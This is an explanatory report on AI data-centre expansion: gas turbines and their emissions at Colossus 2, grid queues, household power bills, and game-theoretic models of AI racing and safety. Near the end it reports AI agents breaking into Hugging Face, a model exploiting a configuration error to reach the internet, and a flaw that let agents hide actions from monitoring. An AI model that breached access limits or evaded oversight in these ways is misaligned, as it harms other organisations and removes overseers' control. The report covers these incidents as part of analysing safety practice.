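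Power stations also use water, and the amount depends on the type of plant. The table's water figures are medians from a 2012 review by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Its emissions figures are based on assumed rates of 0.5 tonnes of CO₂ per megawatt-hour for small gas turbines and 1 tonne for coal.

| Source of the 8.4 TWh | CO₂ (million tonnes) | Water at the power station (billion litres) |
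|---|---|---|
| Efficient gas plant with cooling towers | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Small gas turbines | 4.2 | Little |
| Coal plant with cooling towers | 8.4 | 22 |
| Wind or solar | Almost none | Almost none |

Air cooling uses more electricity. If it raised the PUE from 1.2 to 1.3, the site would need another 0.7 TWh, and an efficient gas plant would evaporate about half a billion litres of water to generate it. Air cooling would still save far more water than that at the site. However, the totals can mislead because a litre matters more in a dry valley than beside a large river.

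A dispute in Chile shows that builders can change their cooling when they have to. Marciniak recounts that in February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the approval of Google's planned data centre at Cerrillos, near Santiago, because the assessment had left out climate change's effect on the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and announced that its replacement would use air cooling.

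### Why builders don't wait for the grid

The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). At that rate, a month's delay costs at least $830,000 per megawatt in lost revenue. Electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour, a high price for American industry, costs about $876,000 per megawatt for a year. The revenue from opening a month earlier can therefore pay for most of a year's electricity.

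Revenue isn't profit, but the owner of a finished building full of chips has already paid most of the costs, so delays still lose money. Even a builder with no rivals would lose money by waiting, but one with rivals may also lose customers. Competition therefore probably explains some of the hurry, and the shortage of computing capacity explains much of the rest.

The usual way to avoid the wait is to generate power on site, which the industry calls "behind the meter". The grid still serves most American data centres, but the consultancy SemiAnalysis expects more than half of the capacity added in 2028 to have its own power. The total could exceed 40 GW by then, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). SemiAnalysis sells its energy forecasts to the industry, but signed deals support the forecast shift towards on-site power. Microsoft had contracted for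 over 5 GW of it in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). Google, long the most reluctant to burn gas on site, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County, Texas.

Small turbines are quick to install, and some arrive on trailers. They waste more fuel than a large plant that uses its exhaust heat to make steam, which adds 0.8 million tonnes of CO₂ a year in the table. These extra emissions come from haste, even when the data centre meets demand that any builder would have met. Haste isn't always the only reason for choosing small turbines, though, because large ones are scarce and some buyers face waits of more than five years.

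### The turbines at Colossus 2

Clubic's *Le data center xAI d’Elon Musk fonctionnerait avec près de 50 turbines* reports that SpaceX ran Colossus 1, its first site in Memphis, on up to 35 gas turbines without a permit from June 2024. Fifteen of them received a permit in July 2025. The turbines for Colossus 2 are in Southaven, Mississippi, and send electricity across the state line to Tennessee. Epoch AI suggests that SpaceX may have put them there to get faster approval.

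Mississippi's environmental regulator let the turbines run for up to a year without air permits because they stood on flatbed trailers and so counted as mobile. The site had at least 27 in early April 2026, 46 by May and 69 by July, when they could supply about 1,775 MW. Tom's Hardware reports a later count of 89 turbines and 2.5 GW, which probably includes some permanent ones, because the extra 20 would average about 36 MW each, compared with 18 MW for the first 27.

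The state's permit board had unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines in March. Desoto County News puts their continuous capacity at about 1.2 GW, which explains the lower long-term limit. At 80% of capacity, they would generate 8.4 TWh a year, the same as in the worked example. Stribling reports in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* that an official told the board that, according to air-quality modelling, the emissions would stay within state and federal standards.

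The civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice in February that it intended to sue over the temporary turbines, and sued in April. xAI argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing, and that the Clean Air Act's provision for citizens' lawsuits was unconstitutional. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected all three arguments, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the case continues and the turbines can keep running for now. But her finding that they aren't mobile sources removes xAI's main defence. The regulator said that it wasn't a party to the case and that the order didn't bind it.

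The federal government has taken the company's side. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the pollution case, arguing that shutting down Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official testified that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that in October the department filed a claim against the NAACP itself, seeking a declaration that the government can end the lawsuit.

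No published measurements establish how much the turbines pollute. The NAACP's complaint estimates that the first 27 could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone. Clubic gives 2,508 tonnes for 33 turbines, compared with 1,077 tonnes for Memphis airport, previously the area's largest source. In a July letter, the congressman Frank Pallone cited research that put the figure for Colossus 2 at roughly 5,000 tons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). The turbine figures are estimates of potential emissions, and actual emissions depend on how many turbines run, for how long and with what filters. SpaceX says it is adding advanced emission controls. The surrounding county already has a failing grade for ozone from the American Lung Association, so any extra ozone would worsen an existing problem.

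SpaceX agreed in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines within a year. In November the permit board upheld its approval of the permanent ones after a two-day hearing (Illan Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The Tennessee Valley Authority connected Colossus 2 to its grid around the start of December. Musk expects the connection to supply "almost a gigawatt", but the utility hasn't confirmed any figure (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*).

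Skidmore says the site began operating in January, so the turbines let it start about eleven months before it had grid power. If it ran at an average of 500 MW during that time, the early start was worth about $4.6 billion by Cleanview's lower estimate, though the part of the site that trained Grok earned nothing directly.

Fines are small compared with a data centre's revenue. SpaceX also began building in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff, and told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. A 1 GW site earning $10 million per megawatt a year takes in that much in less than six hours. A fine of this size can't deter a company from starting early, but a court order to stop the turbines could, which may be why both sides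 are fighting so hard over the lawsuit.

### Requests for power that may never be used

Developers who want a grid connection have good reason to request several. Suppose a developer needs 1 GW, and each utility it approaches has an independent 30% chance of delivering in time. Applying to four utilities raises the chance that at least one does to 76%. If applying is cheap, the developer applies to all four, and each utility plans for 1 GW of demand, though the developer needs only 1 GW in total. Rival developers hoping to serve the same tenant may do the same.

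Large electricity users in Texas have asked ERCOT, the state's grid operator, for 474 GW, more than five times the record peak demand, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*. The head of the state's utility commission doubts that much of this will be built. Uptime Institute expects builders to use about a quarter of the power in large proposals. In Texas, that would be almost 120 GW, still more than the record peak, so planners can't simply discount the requests by the usual proportion.

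A utility that builds for all the requests will build too much. Suppose it spends $500 million on lines and substations for a data centre that never opens. Recovering that money over 40 years at a 7% return would cost about $37.5 million a year, or about $37.50 per household if a million households had to pay for it. But if the utility ignores the requests, it may leave a real factory or housing estate without power.

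Texas tries to put more of this risk on developers. Senate Bill 6 requires an applicant to show that it controls a site, pay most of the cost of the grid upgrades it needs, and accept disconnection in an emergency. The site requirement should discourage the weakest requests, but a rich developer can still control land in four places.

Other countries have restricted who gets connected to the grid. Data centres' share of Irish electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and the regulator now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage that matches their maximum demand. In the Netherlands, where more than 10,000 businesses and institutions have been waiting for grid capacity, the regulator lets network companies put some public needs ahead of earlier applicants. The companies can also take back capacity that customers have reserved but not used, which discourages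 hoarding.

First-come, first-served queues give priority to whoever applies earliest, regardless of what the power is for. In West London, where data centres cluster along the M4 motorway, grid companies warned some housing developers from 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Marciniak notes that population growth and electrification also contributed to the shortage of grid capacity.

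### What households pay

A new data centre can lower other customers' bills or raise them. Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 TWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data centre adds 2 TWh of demand. If the network already has enough spare capacity, the same cost is spread over more electricity and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If serving the data centre requires another $300 million a year, the charge rises to 10.8 cents for everyone.

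Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that, in the years up to 2024, average electricity prices had tended to rise less in American states where demand had grown. But many grids had spare capacity for part of that period, so the result may not hold for grids that have since run out of it.

PJM, the grid operator for Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 eastern states, is running short of generating capacity. It pays power stations in advance to be available at peak demand, and uses a demand forecast to decide how much capacity it needs. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day to $270 for the year that began in June 2025. If the whole increase were passed on, a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $15 more a month. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's $14.7 billion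 cost to existing and expected data centres.

Power companies and data centre owners dispute how much of the increase data centres caused. Old power stations had also closed, and PJM had changed its rules to give gas plants less credit for being available in extreme weather. The monitor estimated only what the auction would have cost without data centres if everything else had stayed the same. Because its figure includes expected demand, speculative plans can raise household bills before any power line is built, and households may be paying for data centres that never open.

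Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the PJM region. In 2024 the state legislature's audit commission found that these data centres were paying the full cost of their electricity service, but it estimated that the power plants and lines needed for future demand could add $14–37 a month to a typical household's costs. Data centres can make electricity more expensive for their neighbours even when they pay their own share, because everyone buys from the same limited supply.

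Promises to protect households can also weaken. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that Entergy, the utility that is to power Meta's very large site in Louisiana, has retreated from assurances that its other customers wouldn't pay for the new infrastructure. Off-grid gas plants avoid this problem because they need no new public lines, but they compete with households and power stations for gas.

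### Could competition make the power cleaner?

The IEA expects renewable sources to meet about half of the growth in data centres' electricity demand, with gas and coal supplying much of the rest. Generating the example site's 8.4 TWh a year from wind would take 2.7 GW of turbines running at 35% of capacity on average, but their output wouldn't always match the site's demand. The site would need about 23 GWh of stored electricity to get through a day without wind. SpaceX has 1,377 Tesla Megapack batteries at Colossus 2, which at about 3.9 MWh each could run the example site for less than six hours. A data centre that buys enough wind power to cover its annual use may therefore still rely on fossil fuels on calm days.

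Whether more renewable power reduces emissions also depends on how developers respond to it. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models this as a game. A policymaker, who cares about everyone's welfare, first decides how much renewable capacity to provide for AI. A developer then chooses how capable to make its AI, on a scale x from 0 to 1, where 1 is the frontier. Reaching x takes k × x^(1+α) units of energy, so a higher α means energy needs rise faster as capability improves.

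The outcome depends on whether the market value of capability grows faster or slower than the energy it takes. In a simplified version, suppose frontier AI is worth 10 and would cost 8 to run on fossil power. If value and energy use both grow with x², the profit is

10x² − 8x² = 2x²

and the developer goes all the way to the frontier. If value grows only in proportion to x, the profit is 10x − 8x². The developer stops at x = 0.625 and uses 39% as much energy. Providing cheaper renewable power at a cost of 5 would now take it to the frontier without fossil fuels, but only if there were enough for all its needs.

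Gui and Dai call the bad outcome an "adaptation trap". When AI's value keeps up with its energy use, developers build frontier AI even on fossil power, and extra renewable capacity may support more AI without replacing all the gas. Climate damage makes this worse by making AI more valuable for coping with floods and storms, strengthening the case for running it despite its emissions. When AI's energy needs grow faster than its value, climate damage can instead justify enough renewable capacity to supply all of its electricity.

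Competition between developers can help in this model, because it reduces their profit margins and makes them care more about energy costs. In the first example, suppose competition cuts the value of frontier AI to each developer from 10 to 7. Running it on fossil power at a cost of 8 is no longer profitable, but running it on renewable power at 5 still is. If the value started at 20 and fell to 14, both would remain profitable, and the developers could stay in the trap. Gui and Dai likewise find that competition promotes cleaner development when the market is moderately valuable, but not when it is very valuable.

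Current conditions look more like the very valuable market. At $100 per megawatt-hour, electricity costs less than a tenth of the revenue that Cleanview expects from each megawatt, so gas might remain affordable even if AI prices fell sharply. The model also leaves out the cost of delay, because it covers a single period and doesn't account for which power source is available first. This probably makes competition look cleaner than it is during a shortage, although the model's more hopeful result could apply if AI prices slump.

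More efficient chips may not reduce electricity use either. In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) note that efficiency gains let data centres do 550% more computing between 2010 and 2018 with only about 6% more electricity. But they argue that models which improve by "thinking" for longer can use up any saving, because more computing keeps producing better answers. Competition strengthens this effect. If every firm's chips become twice as efficient, a firm that halves its power use does no more computing than before, while a rival that keeps its power use the same does twice as much. Users may eventually stop paying for slightly better answers, but in 2026 builders are using nearly all the power they can get.

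### Local opposition and the Texas pause

Much of the benefit of a data centre goes to users and owners far away, while its noise and exhaust affect the people living nearby. In Southaven, Gaffney describes a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall does little to block. One resident, Taylor Logsdon, says it keeps her children awake, and she doesn't think the family could afford to move. The city expects more than $20 million a year in extra revenue from 2028, about a quarter of its current budget. That money could pay for better services, but it will compensate the people closest to the turbines only if the city decides to spend it on them.

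A construction boom can also raise rents. In Abilene, home of OpenAI's Stargate site, average rent rose by nearly 50% in a year to about $2,600 a month, according to UA.News. Construction workers probably account for much of the added demand for housing, and many will leave when the work ends. Oracle promised 1,000 permanent jobs, but the *Texas Tribune* estimated that the campus would need only about 100 people to operate it.

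Opposition has begun to affect elections and construction. Harress reports that American voters overwhelmingly rejected data centre projects and proposals in local votes on 3 November 2026. The regulatory research firm RegLayer counted at least 47 major projects that faced permit delays or organised opposition during the year, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* (2026). The count combines ordinary permit delays with organised opposition, so it doesn't measure how many projects residents stopped.

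Texas went furthest, under its Republican governor, Greg Abbott. In August he in effect suspended new grid connections for data centres, and in September he told the state's environmental regulator to pause their permits, pending an audit of their effects on communities. He lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to stop all approvals until the state passed a law to protect residents. Voters had many other reasons to choose between them, so the result is not a clear measure of opinion on data centres.

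The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before Hinojosa could take office. Within days it approved 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. Texas has now permitted 24 GW of such plants, but only about 3 GW is operating or under construction. Much of the rest is waiting for a developer or customer to go ahead, so adding up permits can overstate future emissions, just as adding up grid requests overstates demand.

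Some builders haven't waited for permits. SpaceX received one for 35 temporary turbines at its Starbase site after satellite images showed it had already begun installing them. A campus that Nexus Data Centers is building for Anthropic near Dallas is in a riskier position, because it will have no grid connection and its only permit covers about 490 MW of the 1.6 GW planned. Cleanview sees no way for the second permit to arrive before Governor Abbott leaves office on 19 January, but expects the state to approve another 6–10 GW for other projects by then, since a promised pause gives developers another reason to hurry.

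## How the competition affects AI safety

A faulty AI model can do harm far from the data centre where it was trained. The worst case researchers discuss is a catastrophe for everyone, including developers, such as a very capable model escaping its makers' control. Building more data centres could raise this risk indirectly, by making developers hurry or by letting AI improve faster than the methods for keeping it safe. It could also lower the risk by providing chips that safety work needs.

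### Four ways in which building could raise the risk

Developers who are racing may spend less time on testing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer who delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one. A larger data centre could add to this pressure, because it can finish training a model sooner while some tests take as long as before. This pressure alone doesn't show that tests have become shorter. To find out, researchers would have to compare how long developers tested each model and check whether they stopped early when a rival was about to release something.

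The most specific example, from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), is that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders had resigned. This is some evidence of OpenAI's priorities at the time, but it doesn't show whether competition caused the decision.

Racing developers may also give less compute to safety, which uses the same chips as their other work. OpenAI now runs automated checks on much of its models' activity, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these add an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference they cover. If the monitored models occupy 100,000 chips, the checks would need another 20,000. A developer short of chips has an obvious reason to cut back on these checks, while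 one with plenty can run them more easily. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger. Anthropic's published total for spending on training, research and internal use, for example, presumably includes safety work but doesn't list it separately.

A third worry is that the cost of data centres pushes developers to release models before the models are ready. A developer without other income needs revenue to meet its upcoming lease payments, loan payments and minimum purchases. Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision to release, because the firm can't recover it either way.

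Large debts could make a developer more willing to release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer will go bankrupt unless it releases a new model, and the release has a 90% chance of earning $20 billion and a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of harm to other people. On average, society loses $2 billion from the release, but the owners expect to gain $18 billion, and they lose the company if they wait. This argument is still conjecture. Large debts could also make a developer more careful, since a serious accident might lead to lawsuits or a forced shutdown and cut off its income.

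Finally, chips keep arriving while a developer pauses training. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, it will have four times as much after a one-year pause, and its models could then improve much faster than before. The pauses of 2026 were too short to test this.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Economists have built several models of a race in which one mistake hurts every competitor. None includes the decision to build a data centre, but they show when developers would use their compute to develop AI as fast as possible.

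Tan's model has the most alarming result: the cost of a catastrophe has no effect on whether two rivals race, however high it is. Each rival can be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the first firm gets its whole value, V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each firm D. The expected payoffs are

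first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

A firm wants to be first if the upper line is larger. Both lines include (1 − π)D, which cancels, so the condition is πV > I.

Suppose I is 100 and the AI has a 60% chance of being safe. The table shows how valuable AGI has to be for each of three conditions to hold.

| Cost of catastrophe to each firm | Being first beats being second | Deploying pays for the first firm | Deploying pays for both firms together |
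|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 | 833 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 167 | 6,833 | 13,500 |

If AGI is worth 500 and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, the firm that deploys first expects to lose 200. It deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 400 if it came second. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AGI values that are high enough to trigger deployment but too low to justify it. A worse catastrophe widens this range because it raises the value needed to justify deployment but not the value that triggers it.

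The cancellation works only if the risk is the same whichever firm deploys. Suppose instead that the rival would test for longer, so that its AI would be safe with probability 70%. By going first, the firm now raises the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 40%, and it wants to do so only if

0.6V − 100 > 0.1 × D

The cost of the catastrophe, D, no longer cancels out, so it deters the firm again. AGI must be worth 333 instead of 167 if D is 1,000, and 1,833 if D is 10,000.

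Tan considers the opposite case, where a firm believes that its own AI is the safer one. If it puts the chance that its own AI is safe at 60% and its rival's at 55%, a D of 1,000 lowers the trigger from 167 to 83, and a D of 2,000 lowers it to zero. Such a firm races because it fears a catastrophe. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who can't all be right that their own AI is safer.

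So the result depends on what a firm thinks waiting would achieve. Waiting doesn't help if the rival is about to deploy something equally dangerous. But it lowers the risk if it gives safety researchers more time or makes the rival less hurried, and that reduction matters more when the catastrophe would be worse. Tan assumes that the race is already under way. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the firms choose before the race starts and can stably cooperate once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

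The model's result also depends on the winner taking nearly all the value. If the second firm gets 30% of the value, the trigger rises from 167 to 417, and if the two share equally, neither gains by going first. Today's developers keep many of their customers when they fall behind, and they can copy some of the leader's progress. AGI might change that, but this is an assumption, since nobody has deployed AGI.

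### When rivals slow down together

Firms in Tan's model make a single decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time and respond to each other. Each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop AI at top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

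Suppose that at top speed a firm's own progress adds 40% a year to its profits, and its rival's progress takes away 20%. Safety research moves at half the top speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both slow down to the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow by 10%. Racing adds 10 percentage points a year to their profit growth, so they race if the risk of disaster is below about 10% a year.

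A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its own 40%, or 20% a year. If the risk is above 20%, it prefers to slow down even if its rival doesn't, so permanent racing can't last. If the risk is between 10% and 20%, either racing or slowing down can last, because each firm slows down if it expects the other to do the same in response, and races if it expects the other to race regardless.

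"Low" risk here means low compared with the firms' profits. In this example, both firms would keep racing at a 9% yearly risk of disaster, because they count only the profits they would lose. Most other people would presumably find that risk intolerable.

Extending the example shows how more compute could affect the decision to race. If new data centres doubled the firms' top speed and safety research stayed as slow as before, the two limits would rise from 10% and 20% to 30% and 60%, so firms would race at risks that had previously made them stop. If safety research also became twice as fast, the limits would be 20% and 40%. More compute makes racing more attractive in both cases, but less so if safety research speeds up too.

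A firm that is ahead lets its rival catch up if safety research is only a little behind. It pauses until the rival draws level, and both pace from then on. If safety research is far behind, waiting would take too long, so the leader keeps racing. The choice can be very close. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader races because slowing down for a while against a rival who never slows would cost it only about 1.5% of its expected profits.

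Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. A firm could race in secret, build a lead, and keep much of the benefit even after its rival found out and began racing too. In the example above, with a discount rate of 25% and a disaster risk of 15% a year, pacing can continue if each firm's progress becomes public within about four years. If the risk is 11%, progress must become public within about eight months. Satellite images can reveal a rival's data centre but not the models inside it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within each company could shorten the delay by tracking models before their release.

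*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms deciding when to stop developing AI. In the model, a firm that stops can't start again. Only further development is dangerous, so firms can safely keep selling what they have. If each firm can see immediately when another stops, competition leads them to develop AI further than a firm without a serious rival would, but only up to a limit.

Suppose two firms share a fixed market. A one-year lead gives a firm 73% of the market, and each year of development adds 10 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after about 1.6 years, when it would have 84% of the market and too little left to gain to justify the risk. Two firms that are level could each still gain a lot by pulling ahead, so they might continue for up to five years, when the risk reaches 50% a year. They would go no further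 because each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too.

In the model, if each firm would learn too slowly that its rival had stopped, both may continue until there is a disaster. Faster news mostly helps, but each firm may then wait for the other to stop first. When each firm thinks it quite likely that its rival would never stop, stopping seems pointless, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.

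### How much of the speed comes from competition

A developer may go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals, or because most of the harm from an accident would fall on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes. In the paper's model, three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would last 69 months and the risk would be about 6%.

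The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. He measures the danger as a hazard, which is close to a probability when small. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for later profits. A developer deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it requires three times that reduction, or 0.75%. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the largest share of the market, so it requires another 7.5%. A racing developer therefore refuses any delay that reduces the danger by less than about 8.3% a month.

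Competition for the market seems to explain nearly all of the speed, but this is partly because Gan set the strength of the competition so that the developers would choose the speed in the scenario. The 7.5% is therefore what competition would have to contribute if the scenario were right, not a measurement of how real developers behave.

The two causes also reinforce each other, so the effect attributed to each depends on which one Gan removes first. The table shows how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule comes from competition for the market.

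| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Due to competition, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Due to competition, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

If racing carries a risk below about 12%, no strength of competition fits the assumed speed, because developers would race that fast simply to get their profits sooner. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10%, though these aren't estimates for a race of this kind. The claim that competition explains most of the speed therefore holds only for people who think the danger is very high.

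The finding about acting alone depends less on how Gan divides up the causes. If one developer almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The risk rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly conclude that AGI is more dangerous when it arrives if more firms share the same pool of resources. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and more of the pool goes to speed as the number of firms grows. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Firms below that size expect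 to gain from achieving AGI, while those above it race even though they expect to lose. More data centres could therefore either increase or reduce the danger in this model.

Gan also finds that the race would slow if every developer published its research findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, however, developers publish late and keep a lot secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. If they did share their findings, they would also avoid some of the duplicated research that takes up so much computing capacity.

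### What a lead and more compute can buy

People who favour building quickly can argue that a developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Gan's model gives an idea of how much care a lead would allow. A developer that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its compute finishes the takeoff period in 22 months instead of 18, so with a four-month lead it could do this and still finish level with its rivals. A lead of six and a half months, the estimated gap between American and Chinese models, would let it cut research to about 17%. But an American developer could safely use all of that time only if its American rivals slowed down as well.

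The leader also has to know that it is ahead. Tan argues that if monitoring shows that a rival is far behind, the leader can stop worrying about being beaten and deploy only when the benefits justify the risk. The same information can be dangerous near the end of the race, because a rival that sees it is about to lose might rush to release an unsafe system. A leader might also choose not to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case.

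Building faster gives a firm a lead, and so time to be careful, only if its rivals don't match it. If they all build faster, none of them gains that time, and each can train its next model sooner. Gaining time for safety is therefore a good reason for one developer to build more, or for one country to restrict another's access to chips, but a poor reason for everyone to build more.

A better argument is that more compute allows more safety research. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every developer's compute lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if developers didn't respond by racing harder, raising the share of compute they put into other research from 50% to 75% and leaving none for customers. The 5% starting point is an assumption. The model also leaves out much of the benefit of a bigger data centre, because it counts the share of chips used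 for safety research rather than the number. In reality, a developer with five times as many chips could give safety research five times as many without taking any from other work.

Rivals can also expose each other's failures. A competitor has the skill to find a dangerous flaw and a commercial reason to publicise it, whereas a sole developer might be able to keep it quiet. The evidence from 2026 supports a slightly different point, that outsiders find flaws developers miss. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting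 its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Neither group competes with OpenAI, so a sole developer could have benefited in the same way by giving them access. Rivalry would help mainly if it made developers more willing to give that access.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and in early August it found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It used the time to isolate untrusted code, restrict network access and extend its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace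 of scaling".

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this three weeks later.

These pauses are evidence that a developer can sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI stopped without waiting for an agreement with its rivals, and accepted what Help Net Security describes as significant costs and delays to its research. But the pauses only weakly contradict the race models, because they lasted weeks and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked another company, and it eventually had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. A developer bears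 much of the blame for such incidents itself, so the harm doesn't cancel out as it does for a shared catastrophe in Tan's model. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment for this reason.

The industry kept building. In October, after both pauses, the four largest builders still expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Much of OpenAI's computing capacity belongs to other companies, such as Oracle at Abilene, and a tenant's decision to pause some of its training gave them no obvious reason to stop building. The industry's totals can't show whether OpenAI postponed any orders of its own.

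A developer can therefore stop training within days while its suppliers go on adding chips under plans made years earlier. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by only about 5% during a two-week pause, which hardly matters, but it quadruples during a year's pause. Suppose Gan's three developers stopped capability research for a year at the start of the takeoff period. With four times as much compute when they resumed, they would need only 11 months instead of 18 to complete the period, so the year's pause would delay its end by about five months.

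The effect on risk depends on what safety researchers learn in the meantime. Gan's scenario puts the risk at 75% without a pause, and at 40% after a year's pause in which compute stops growing but safety research continues. His equations also give the other three results in this table:

| During a one-year pause | Compute stops growing | Compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research continues as before | 40% | 52% |
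| Safety research learns nothing | 76% | 87% |

If safety research continues during the pause, the extra chips cancel about a third of the pause's benefit, but it is still well worth having. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, it makes matters worse, because developers then rush through the dangerous stages with less knowledge than they would have had without a pause. This could happen if researchers can learn to control more capable models only by studying those models. Gan assumes they can learn just as quickly from older models.

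OpenAI seems to have recognised the importance of safety and alignment work in August, when it moved that work into its newly secured systems first, while many other jobs had to wait.

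## Who controls the computing capacity

The owner, the tenant and the chip supplier each control part of what happens at a data centre, and at least one government can regulate all three. In 2026, for example, OpenAI could pause its own training but could not stop Oracle from installing more chips at Abilene.

### Owners, tenants, suppliers and states

The owner decides who may rent the chips and at what price, and it can remove a tenant if the contract allows. It can also often tell a large training run from inference by the power draw, network traffic and number of chips in use, but it can't tell from these what the model has learned.

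The tenant decides what the chips compute. At New Carlisle, Anthropic chooses which models to train and which customers to serve, while Amazon decides whether to add another building. A long contract protects the tenant from higher prices until the contract expires.

A chip supplier has most of its power before the sale, when it can decide which customers get scarce chips first. Large buyers pay less. Epoch AI cites an estimate that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds, younger companies that mainly rent out accelerators. A credible alternative also limits what the supplier can charge. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI saved about 30% on its computing fleet because it could threaten to use Google's chips, even though it had not yet installed any. After the sale, a supplier can withhold software updates and spare parts, but Nvidia has denied that it can switch its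 chips off remotely.

A government can forbid all these companies to serve a particular country, as American export controls do. An excluded country has few other sellers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and Huawei seems to sell almost all of its accelerators inside China.

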